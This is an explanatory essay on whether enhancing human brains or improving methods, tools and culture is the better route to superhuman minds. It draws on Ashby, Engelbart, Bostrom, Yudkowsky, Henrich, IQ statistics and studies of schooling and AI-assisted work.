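# Intelligence amplification: whether better brains lead to superhuman minds

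## What is intelligence amplification, and what are a mind's hardware and software?

Intelligence amplification means raising human cognitive ability, either by changing the brain or by giving people better methods, tools or organisation. Its advocates usually propose it as an alternative to building artificial minds, one that improves the only kind of general intelligence evolution has already produced. Schooling, coffee and search engines are familiar, modest forms of amplification. Strong amplification would take people well beyond the most capable humans now alive. A superhuman mind would go further still, greatly exceeding the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field.

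Much of the argument about whether people could develop superhuman minds depends on the claim that a more powerful brain is the decisive enhancement. The standard reply is that a more powerful brain helps little if its owner keeps thinking in the same ways.

Amplification can mean quite different things. For example, a drug that improved working memory might let more people multiply 4,718 by 2,963 in their heads. The column method lets almost any schoolchild do it on paper, and a calculator does it for them. The drug changes the brain, the column method changes what the person has learned, and the calculator adds something outside the person. These differences matter in practice because a method can spread through lessons alone, while a calculator stops helping when its battery dies. The categories do overlap. Column multiplication needs paper, and a brain-computer interface (a device that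 reads signals from neurons, writes signals to them, or both) is a tool that may sit inside the skull.

### A short history

The idea of an intelligence amplifier comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) treated problem-solving as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. A small selection can set off a much larger one. Choosing which of two plumbers to telephone takes one bit, the information in a single yes or no. A secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 others makes a selection of 15.6 bits. Ashby wanted machines to do the secretary's part. He put little hope in better brains, and compared the search for cleverer people to a Roman scheme for breeding stronger slaves, when the real advance in power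 came with the steam engine.

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, added the idea of a close working partnership between person and computer. Licklider, a psychologist, wanted one because he had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements to a common form. He acknowledged that he was the only subject. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, broadened what was to be improved from the person alone to a trained person together with artifacts, language and methods.

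The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of feedback. Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The reasoning doesn't require the designer to be a machine. People clever enough to find better ways of making people clever would set off the same loop, though it might be slow if each round had to wait for children to grow up.

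In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought networks and interfaces were probably an easier route than pure artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

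Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, focused on changing the brain itself through neurosurgery and drugs, and proposed the rule named in the title, that any simple major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), systematically compared the routes to superintelligence and distinguished the ways a mind might be superior.

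Vinge used "Intelligence Amplification" only for networks and interfaces and listed biology separately, but Yudkowsky's later essay applies the term to alterations of the brain. Two writers who agree on the facts can disagree about the prospects of "IA" because they mean different things by it.

### The distinction in a computer

A computer's hardware and software are clearly separate. The hardware is the processors, memory, power supply and the connections between them. The software is the instructions the processors carry out. A user can change the program while keeping the same machine, or run the same program on a faster machine, and measure the effect of each change separately.

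In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, also from 1956, Ashby gives an example of how unequal the two kinds of change can be. A searcher wants to find one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates contains about 10^73 atoms. Testing them one at a time, at a million a second, would take around 10^67 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. If the searcher instead asks which half of the atoms includes the right one, and keeps halving at one question per second, the search takes about 243 questions, or just over four minutes, because 2^243 is about 10^73.

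The better procedure far outperformed the tester that ran a million times faster. But halving works only when a single question can rule out half the possibilities. In a search without that kind of structure, extra speed may be the only thing that helps.

### Why the distinction only partly fits a brain

By analogy with a computer, a mind's hardware is the physical resources it uses to think. These are the number, speed, energy supply and wiring of its processing elements, which in a brain are mainly neurons. The mind's software is the procedures that run on those resources.

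A brain stores what it learns largely by changing the connections between neurons, so learning to read slightly changes a child's brain tissue. There is no separate program that a surgeon could copy into another head. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the forms of superintelligence, lists easy editing and unlimited duplication among the advantages of digital minds. Brains lack both because they have no such program. A brain also cannot reassign its parts at will. As Yudkowsky observed, a cluster of a few million neurons cannot process sound one moment and vision the next, but an ordinary processor routinely switches between such tasks.

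The distinction between hardware and software still partly holds. Learning French through the eyes and ears rearranges connections in the brain, but it does not enlarge the cortex or increase its blood supply. Size, signalling speed and energy supply are hardware on any definition. The fine pattern of connections is both hardware and software, so it makes more sense to ask whether a change to it comes from experience or from physical intervention.

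The word "software" has a second, more serious ambiguity. Some of a mind's procedures are inborn, such as whatever lets a human infant, but not a kitten in the same house, pick up a language from overheard talk. Others are learned, such as long division, the controlled experiment, or the habit of checking a proof backwards. Ashby described how the two connect. Genes have too little capacity to specify an adult brain in detail. They build some basic regulators in the embryo, and after birth these use information from the environment that the genes lack to shape the cerebral cortex into a far more capable regulator. The inborn procedures are therefore largely ways of acquiring the learned ones.

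The two senses of "software" are easy to confuse, and Yudkowsky himself uses both. His 1996 essay recommends improving the mind through "hardware, not software", where software means the contents of the mind, such as the better ways of thinking that people have tried to teach one another since Socrates. *New report*, which outlines his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), describes most of the difference between *Homo sapiens* and the small-brained ape-man *Australopithecus* as "probably improved software", where software means inborn algorithms.

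The two statements are compatible. Teaching cannot install an inborn algorithm, but genes or surgery conceivably could, so it counts as *hardware* under the 1996 distinction. But a reader who applies one text's sense of the terms to the other will find support for a view that its author did not hold. Someone who argues that humans owe their success to software may mean that evolution produced better learning algorithms, which is an argument for working on the brain, or that humans accumulated culture, which is an argument for working on schools and institutions.

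### What IQ measures

Claims about amplification often include a number, usually an IQ. An IQ test includes a range of tasks, such as defining words, continuing a series, completing a pattern, and repeating digits backwards. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, so a combined score also helps predict performance on mental work that isn't in the test.

The combined score is a count of successes, which means little by itself. To turn it into an IQ, the publisher gives the test to a norming sample, typically a few thousand people, and works out where each raw score falls among people of the same age. The publisher then maps those positions onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread in a population) of 15. A person with an IQ of 130 is therefore two SDs above the average, ahead of about 98 per cent of the population.

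So the scale ranks people against one another. It has no zero and no unit of ability, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the ability of an IQ of 70. If a treatment raised everyone's ability by the same amount, the next norming would reset the average to 100, and the scores would no longer show the gain.

Rarity grows very fast towards the top. If the bell curve holds exactly, the expected numbers are these:

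| IQ | SDs above the mean | Share of people at or above | Expected among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 205 | 7 | about 1 in a trillion | 0.01 |

An IQ of 200 sits at 6.67 SDs, or about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the number of people alive. No publisher can find such people to calibrate a test on. The ablest person in a random sample of 2,000 will usually come out somewhere around 150, and the main Wechsler scales for adults stop at 160. A harder paper would not solve the problem, because what is missing is the population to rank the person in. (The IQs of 200 that turn up in biographies of prodigies often come from an older formula for children, which divided mental age by actual age: a six-year-old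 who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 200. That is a statement about being early.)

Far from the mean, the bell curve is itself an assumption, and height shows how it can fail. Men average about 176 cm with an SD of about 7, so a man seven SDs above the mean would stand 225 cm tall. Robert Wadlow, whose pituitary gland produced far too much growth hormone, reached 272 cm, nearly 14 SDs above the mean, where the curve predicts that nobody will ever be. A tape measure still works at that height, but we have no equivalent instrument for intelligence.

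Ashby makes both mistakes in his paper. He pointed to Wechsler's distribution, with few people over 150 and none over 200, as proof that human intellect is bounded in the way that muscle is. But on a scale built like this one, we should expect to find nobody over 200, whatever the biological limits are. He also imagined an amplifier that would give its user an IQ of a million. He based this figure on a workman whose muscles supply a tenth of a horsepower but who controls machinery supplying a thousand, ten thousand times as much. Ashby multiplied an IQ of 100 by the same ratio, but IQ scores, unlike horsepower, can't be meaningfully multiplied.

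A forecast that some treatment will produce people with an IQ of 200 can still mean that they would have several times as much of whatever separates people with an IQ of 130 from people with an IQ of 100. Whether such additions would continue to bring benefits beyond the human range is an empirical question, and no test score yet provides evidence about it.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

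IQ stops being a useful measure at the point where strong amplification begins, so we have to describe minds beyond that point by what they could do. Bostrom distinguished three forms such minds could take.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. An obvious example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain does. If it ran a thousand times faster than the original brain, it would do a year of thinking in under nine hours.

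A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when more members join or when they are better organised. Companies and scientific fields are weak versions. *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Leo and Pablo, defines the full version as a system that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A research community with thousands of times as many members as today's might qualify if it had some way to keep them usefully informed of one another's work.

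A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it may be no faster at the work they can do. We can illustrate this only by analogy. Humans would compare to it as chimpanzees compare to humans, and a chimpanzee could not do algebra even if it had more time.

Vinge had already recognized that a faster mind might not be a better one. He called thinking that is only faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living a thousand years as a dog. He added that the answer might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before it was sped up. Collective intelligence also has limits. *Superintelligence 5* points out that one person thinking ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once may be barely faster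 than one. A fast mind should therefore match any comparable group, except perhaps when the group's advantage comes from its members knowing different things.

Speed is clearly a matter of hardware, and good organisation is like a learned method that runs on many people. Quality is harder to classify. It might come from more neurons, better inborn algorithms, or concepts that a culture took centuries to work out, and the case for enlarging or rewiring brains depends heavily on which. The answer matters a little less in Bostrom's scheme, because any of the three forms could eventually build the others. A community of fast but otherwise ordinary minds, for example, might do the research that produces a mind of higher quality. That works only if the research is within their reach, as it would not be for Vinge's dog, however fast its mind ran.

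## Is a more powerful brain the decisive enhancement?

The case for improving brains starts from the fact that every tool, method and institution began as an idea in somebody's head. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, lists the abilities that give humanity its power, among them noticing, remembering, testing and explaining, and traces them all to human brains. On this view, the way to get more of those abilities is to improve brains. Benson-Tilsen prefers to do this through germline engineering, which means choosing or editing the genes a child is born with.

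Yudkowsky had reached a similar view in 1996, when he recommended working on the mind's hardware rather than its contents. He allowed that science and Socrates "count for quite a bit", but thought they weren't enough because "software won't let you change the rules". He thought the mind consisted of modules for tasks such as causal analysis and symbol formation, each tied to particular neurons, and he wanted to change how many neurons a module had.

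Together the two positions make an argument with four premises:

1. Human power over the world comes from things people do with their minds, such as noticing, remembering, inventing and testing.
2. Brains do these things. Methods and tools are products of brains, and they need brains to use them.
3. A better method helps a person make fuller use of a brain, but the brain's basic operations set a ceiling that no method can lift.
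4. People have worked on their methods for millennia, while hardly anyone has worked on the brain itself.

Conclusion: the largest gains in human ability still to be had will come from better brains.

Human ability comes from brains, but this does not show that a more powerful brain is the decisive enhancement. If a town gets all its water from one reservoir but loses half of it through leaking pipes, it needs plumbers more than a deeper reservoir. The argument depends on the claims that brains impose a ceiling on ability and that better methods can add little more.

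Yudkowsky's own later writing contains a counterexample to the idea that software can't change the rules. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. That person would have a brain much like ours but would not recognise the design as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. If learning physics lets people use strategies their ancestors couldn't have recognised as strategies, it has changed something that deserves to be called a rule. Yudkowsky would answer that the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is larger still, and that teaching can't close it.

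Benson-Tilsen grants that wisdom, creativity and judgement depend on mental and social software as well as on brains, but expects little from improving that software because nobody can observe thinking directly or understands it well. Someone who finds a better way to think therefore can't share it as a programmer shares code, and other people can't find the faults in it. This explains fairly well why advice on creativity is so hard to pass on. It applies much less to mathematical proof, another of Benson-Tilsen's examples of mental software, because mathematicians write their proofs down and any trained reader can look for mistakes.

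Whether a more powerful brain is the decisive enhancement also depends on the goal. Benson-Tilsen wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, because creating artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive can solve in the time available. A method that brings a million people up to the level of today's experts would do little for that purpose, though it might do a great deal for medicine.

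### Engelbart's trained person

Engelbart rejected the choice between brains and methods by attributing intelligence to a whole system, which consisted of a trained person with language, artifacts and methods. He called this the "H-LAM/T system". His group at first refused the term "intelligence amplifier" because they had no plan to make anyone cleverer. He then accepted it, reasoning that the whole system would show more intelligence than an unaided person, even though the person's native intelligence stayed the same.

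Engelbart reasoned that people can take only small mental steps, and that they solve large problems by arranging those steps in layers, so that making pencil strokes serves writing, and writing serves organising a committee. A shepherd who can count can remember the number twenty-seven instead of what every sheep looks like. Because the layers depend on one another, a change in a low layer can reorganise everything above it. His example was a writing machine that could copy passages from old drafts, much like a word processor. It would save typing, but he expected the larger benefit to be that writers who could easily rearrange text could put down their thoughts in any order and follow more complicated trails of argument.

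To see how much thinking might depend on tools, Engelbart's group tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Their writing was slower and less precise, and it got larger when they hurried. Engelbart then asked how civilisation would have developed if people with brains as good as ours had never had a handier pencil. He suggested that record-keeping, commerce and long written arguments would all have developed differently. The experiment measured only handwriting. The rest is conjecture, but it is reasonable and directly concerns what happens when equally good brains have better or worse tools.

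Engelbart's framework allows for better brains. He wrote that the human and the artifacts are the system's only physical components, and that its ultimate capability depends on the capabilities of both. He even mentioned special drugs among the changes that researchers might consider in some programmes. But because the brain is only one component, the framework doesn't presume that it should be improved first. Which component to improve depends on the expected gain and the resources required.

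### Ability stored in a culture

In a 2017 essay on why he thought an intelligence explosion impossible, François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras machine-learning library, argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned one small language, no writing and few ideas. Chollet concluded that the environment, not the brain, now limits human intelligence, so better brains alone would not raise it. He also argued that if brains were decisive, people with extraordinary IQs should have extraordinary power over the world, and that they mostly don't.

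Yudkowsky's answer to the test is persuasive. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and he could not have inherited a new mental faculty. A faculty that needs ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, comes together in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for natural selection to favour the parts. Humans therefore share nearly all their complex machinery, and we can learn little from the differences among them about what a substantially different brain could do.

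He argued less successfully against the bottleneck. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster in a simulated world with computers but no new physics or biology experiments, and guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold. That would be an enormous change, and it refutes the idea that brain speed contributes nothing. But on the same guess, 95 percent of the extra speed would be wasted while researchers waited for other things.

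The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has given the cultural account a mathematical form. In his 2004 model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most copies fall short of the original, but copies vary, and now and then somebody surpasses it. With *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where α is how far the typical copy falls short and β measures how much the copies vary. More learners mean more chances of a lucky improvement. If α is seven times β, a hard skill, the population needs about 620 learners to hold on to it, and a smaller one slowly forgets. As *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* points out, this happens although people in small and large populations have the same capacity to learn.

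The evidence for an effect of population size is mixed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the complexity of Oceanic toolkits and rates of technological innovation tend to rise with the logarithm of population, as in Henrich's formula. But music and languages do not clearly change faster in larger populations, and large groups can be less innovative than small ones. In the model of *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, population growth speeds up discovery by less and less, because people have to spend more and more of their time learning what others have found. Innovation also depends on how connected a society is, how accurately it passes on knowledge and how varied its ideas are. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* treats each of these as able to help or harm innovation.

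Henrich's formula also gives a reason to improve brains, because how far a copy falls short (α) depends partly on how well the learner learns. If better brains halved α, the population needed to keep that hard skill would drop from about 620 to 19. In this model, a moderate improvement in every learner can do as much to preserve a skill as a thirtyfold increase in their number. Improving brains may therefore be worthwhile even if culture holds most of what people can do.

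### Toddlers and apes

If culture explains human ability, a young child who has absorbed little of it should not be much cleverer than an ape, except at learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two quantities was larger, and others were social, such as following someone's gaze.

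| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

A human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's. If the extra size simply increased general intelligence, children should have outscored chimpanzees by a similar margin on physical and social tasks. Instead, the children tied with the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for absorbing a culture, through which they later develop their other cognitive abilities. They also mention that the human speciality may instead be reasoning about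 things one can't see, including other people's intentions, since the children did better at working out hidden physical causes, as in the noise task.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such comparisons mistake differences in circumstances for differences between species. The children sat in a laboratory with a parent nearby, while the apes worked through a barrier. The children had never lived in an institution and had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over. The youngest ape was older than any child. In a separate experiment on following a pointing finger to hidden food, two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as children. These faults mostly weaken the social result, but the age gap also makes the physical result harder to interpret, because toddlers were compared with chimpanzees that averaged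 ten years old.

The tie on physical tasks is also weak evidence about whether brain size matters, because the tests barely distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were largely comparable to those of apes, despite the apes' much bigger brains.

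Even if the social result holds, it would still support a claim about brains, because a skill for learning from others that appears at two and a half, well before school, looks like an inborn ability that only a change to the brain could improve. It may not be wholly inborn. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that human infants become so attentive to people because they spend their first year unable to crawl away from them. Either way, culture and brains seem to have shaped each other. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean orangutans, and they also solved problems better when the two were compared in zoos. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016), which reports the comparison, suggests that when animals live by learning from one another, selection also improves their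 ability to learn alone. *Reading wild minds* describes competitive games in which seven primate species' skill at reasoning about an opponent correlated with their brain volume rather than the size of their social groups.

### What learned software has achieved

Schooling is the most thoroughly studied attempt to improve minds by changing their contents. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and found gains of roughly one to five IQ points for each extra year, depending on the kind of study. Children whose birthdays let them start school a year earlier gained 5.23 points, an extra year of basic education added 2.06, and a year of higher education added 1.20. One of the better natural experiments comes from Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972,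 in different districts at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how economists compared the military entrance test scores of over 100,000 young men from districts that had and had not yet made the change, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year.

The figure for higher education is the least secure. No birthday cutoff determines who attends university, so researchers compare students with non-students after adjusting for a childhood IQ test. Because the test score is noisy, the adjustment removes only part of the difference that already existed, and the rest looks like an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* corrects for this and finds a smaller benefit.

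It isn't clear whether this gain comes from education making people better at taking tests or from it changing the brain in ways that improve thinking generally. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that Ritchie and his colleague left the question open. Schooling clearly raises ordinary people within the ordinary range, but almost everyone at the top of that range has already had it, so more schooling is unlikely to produce strong amplification.

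Average IQ scores rose over the twentieth century without any deliberate treatment. The political scientist James Flynn showed in the 1980s that people in many industrial countries had been gaining about three points a decade, which is much too fast for genetic change. At that rate, the average person of a century ago would score around 70 on today's norms, low enough to suggest a disability. But people of that time ran farms and railways, so the scores can't be taken literally. The gains were largest on abstract puzzles and small on vocabulary and arithmetic, and Flynn thought that modern life had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases. Better food and fewer childhood infections probably helped too, so the Flynn effect probably reflects both learned ways of thinking and healthier brain development. Scores later fell among Norwegian conscripts born after the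 mid-1970s. In *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found the same rise and fall between brothers, which rules out a change in which families were having children as the explanation.

Attempts to train a general mental resource directly have mostly failed. Working memory is the small store that holds information while a person uses it, and people with more of it tend to reason better. Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that a few weeks of practice on a demanding memory task raised scores on reasoning tests. When Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined the results of 87 publications, they found that trainees improved on tasks like those they had practised, but showed no convincing improvement in reasoning compared with control groups given other training.

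Such gains can be large but narrow. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised repeating strings of digits for about 230 hours and increased his span from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to hear the digits as race times, so that 3492 became a near-record mile. When the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. The method improved his performance elevenfold on one task without enlarging his underlying memory store, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant in 1996. It also enabled someone with an ordinary store to do something that no unpractised memory could.

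### People working with AI tools

Controlled experiments with AI assistants test Engelbart's idea most directly, since the same people can work with and without the tool. The results have changed as the tools have improved. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. AI made them 19 per cent slower, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 found that programmers from the first trial took around 18 per cent less time with AI. The margin of error included the possibility of no gain, but some participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, which probably hid part of the benefit.

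In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. So a tool can replace part of what a colleague contributes without changing anyone's brain.

An AI assistant may even reduce how much the person in the system learns. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without one, and did not finish significantly faster. Engelbart counted training as part of the system, and here the assistant interfered with it. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these experiments, so the percentages will date quickly, but the difference between what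 a person can do with a tool and what they have learned will still matter.

### Was language a one-time gain?

Advocates of better brains often treat the gap between humans and chimpanzees as their best evidence. They argue that a brain about four times as large, with better inborn algorithms, brought humans an immense return, including walking on the Moon, so a further improvement might do so again. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out the main objection to this inference and works through several rounds of argument about it.

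It is hard to tell how much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees comes from better brains, because humans are also far more numerous and can talk and write. The more of the Moon landing we credit to population and writing, the less we can credit to better brains. But what communication can achieve depends on the brains it connects. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if some device passed skills directly from one to another for a million years.

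One can grant this and still argue that language let thought accumulate across whole populations and centuries, when most of what an animal worked out had previously died with it. If that was a threshold, our ancestors have already crossed it, so better brains can't cross it again and the gain that came with it won't recur.

Humans may have only barely crossed the threshold for accumulating knowledge, though. Speech is a slow and lossy way to share what we know, and thousands of copies of Einstein who could pass complete skills to one another would accumulate knowledge far better than any university. Yudkowsky suggests a sceptic could reply that the first one per cent of accumulation might be worth more than the remaining ninety-nine. A thousand creatures that retain a little of each other's work could then outdo a hundred million that retain nothing, but a thousand perfect sharers could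 still lose to a hundred million poor ones. He counters that if speech and writing had already brought most of the gain, it's hard to see why printing and the industrial revolution that followed brought returns that seem larger still.

A second possible threshold is generality. Humans can grasp ideas that a chimpanzee can't represent, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps there is no level above a mind that can think about anything. Similarly, any general-purpose computer can in principle run any other's programs. Yudkowsky found this less convincing than the argument from communication. Being able to carry out a computation is different from having a brain suited to thinking with it. With endless time and paper, a person who can't learn linear algebra could simulate John von Neumann by hand, one symbol at a time, and still not understand the linear algebra that the simulation understood.

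Yudkowsky concluded that our ancestors probably crossed real thresholds, but that it would be odd if so young a species had already crossed all of them. That seems right, but it supports the case for better brains less than he might wish. If language was a one-time gain, the distance between humans and chimpanzees is poor evidence that improving the brain further would bring a similar gain. If it wasn't, the best example of a later gain is printing, which didn't change the brain. The argument about generality favours the brain, because it concerns what a single mind can understand, however much recorded knowledge it has access to. But Yudkowsky's main evidence for it is his belief that some people probably cannot learn linear algebra, and he cites no study of how many would fail with unlimited time and good teaching.

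### The best minds and the output of a civilisation

A civilisation can produce more without its best individual minds improving. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) reserve "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and call the wider ability to solve problems, for instance with technology, "techne". Techne has grown enormously over recorded history, but intelligence has not. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* stresses that no one person has ever held some of the knowledge involved; for example, no single person knows how to make a passenger jet.

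A 1999 chess game shows how hard it is to separate the effects of individual intelligence and organisation. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, played a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, who discussed their moves online, received advice from a handful of strong young players, and voted. About five thousand people voted on a typical move. Organisation clearly helped, since the team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky takes the result as a sign of how inefficiently human brains combine, and it suggests that one outstanding mind can beat thousands of lesser ones on a problem that is hard to divide.

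But Kasparov had spent decades learning what earlier masters had worked out. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky says that not even von Neumann could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the champions. The same must be true of chess. The intellectual ability we observe in an individual is therefore already partly the product of a civilisation.

The evidence for each side therefore comes from a different comparison. Over recorded history, brains have stayed nearly constant while changes in methods, tools and population size have raised output enormously. Within a single society, people share roughly the same culture but their brains vary a little, and some can do work others can't. Nobody has yet observed a population with today's culture and substantially better brains. For a civilisation's total output, the record favours software, because every large gain in recorded history came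 that way. For problems that require one person to understand a great deal, the ceiling in the third premise may well be real, though no study has located it.

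## Why might better hardware need better software?

The standard reply to the case for better brains is that they help little without better ways of thinking. This can mean three different things, which would limit amplification to very different degrees.

The mildest answer is *complementarity*, which means that better software increases the gain from better hardware. If a mind's ability is its hardware multiplied by its software, two minds with the same hardware could have abilities of 10 and 30 because their software differs. Doubling the hardware would add 10 units to the first mind's ability and 30 to the second's, so the first mind would still double its ability without better software.

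*Necessity* is the much stronger claim that extra hardware doesn't help at all until the software improves. Some computer programs, for example, can use only one processor, so adding seven more doesn't make them run any faster.

A *bottleneck* is a single part that limits a whole system, so that improving the other parts doesn't improve overall performance. Better software therefore helps only if software is the bottleneck. The bottleneck may instead be in the hardware or outside the mind, as when an astronomer has to wait for a telescope.

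If a sceptic shows that brains and methods work best together, that doesn't settle whether a better brain would be very valuable to someone who kept thinking in the same way.

### Complements and substitutes

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book that collects a long argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, includes a simple model of complementarity by Carl Shulman. He imagines a project whose researchers are whole brain emulations, all working on ways to run emulations more cheaply. The project has *h* units of computing hardware and can run *e* researchers on each unit, so its stock of knowledge, *s*, grows at the rate

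d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*),

where *e* depends on what the researchers have already learned. A software improvement that fits 10 per cent more researchers onto each unit adds 10 researchers to a project that had 100, and 100,000 to a project that had a million.

The economist James Miller, in the same book, describes hardware and software as substitutes, meaning that the better one is, the less you need of the other. His view and Shulman's follow from the same formula, though they sound like opposites. If the project wants exactly a thousand researchers, doubling *e* halves the hardware it has to buy. If it wants as many researchers as it can get, doubling *e* makes every further unit of hardware worth twice as much. So whether better software leads to less hardware or more depends on whether the owner needs only a limited number of researchers.

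Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to human evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in a section on the returns on brain size.

### Why a more efficient brain might have shrunk

The argument starts from the fact that an animal can spend the same energy on its brain or its immune system, because cells in both run on the same molecule, ATP. If one more unit of energy would increase reproductive success more in the immune system than in the brain, animals that shifted a little energy towards immunity would leave more descendants. As the shift continued, each unit added to the immune system would do less good, and each unit taken from the brain would do more harm. The shift would stop once the last unit spent on each brought the same benefit.

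The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets it do the same thinking on 19 per cent. The brain could then shrink slightly, leaving more energy for the rest of the body. Natural selection would favour this if the animal already thought well enough for its way of life, since an animal that can outwit a deer gains nothing from outwitting it by a wider margin. Selection would also favour a smaller brain if more thinking would be useful but extra neurons would supply hardly any of it.

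Hominid brains, by contrast, grew about fourfold over five million years, even though larger brains used more energy. (Fourfold is Yudkowsky's round figure. Typical volumes of about 450 cubic centimetres for *Australopithecus* and 1,350 for modern humans give a threefold increase, which supports the argument equally well.) Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains must have continued to provide more thinking, and that more thinking must have continued to improve reproductive success.

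Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Suppose new bulbs give twice as much light for the same electricity. A household that keeps its rooms as bright as before will use half as much electricity, but one that now uses three times as much light will use 50% more electricity. Total electricity use rises whenever the demand for light more than doubles.

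Similarly, if better wiring let each gram of hominid brain do twice the work, and the brain then grew, its total work must have more than doubled. Yudkowsky infers that improved algorithms made additional brain tissue more useful, so the size at which further growth stopped being worthwhile rose about fourfold.

The weakest step is identifying algorithms as the cause. Brains would also have grown if food had become easier to get, making each unit of energy less important to save, or if a more complicated social life had made the same amount of thinking more useful. The growth alone can't distinguish these explanations. Yudkowsky also favours algorithms because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. Others regard the human brain as an ordinary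 primate brain made larger, with language accounting for most of the difference, which leaves less for new algorithms to explain. In *New report*, Yudkowsky himself says only that the rising returns were "presumably" due to better wiring.

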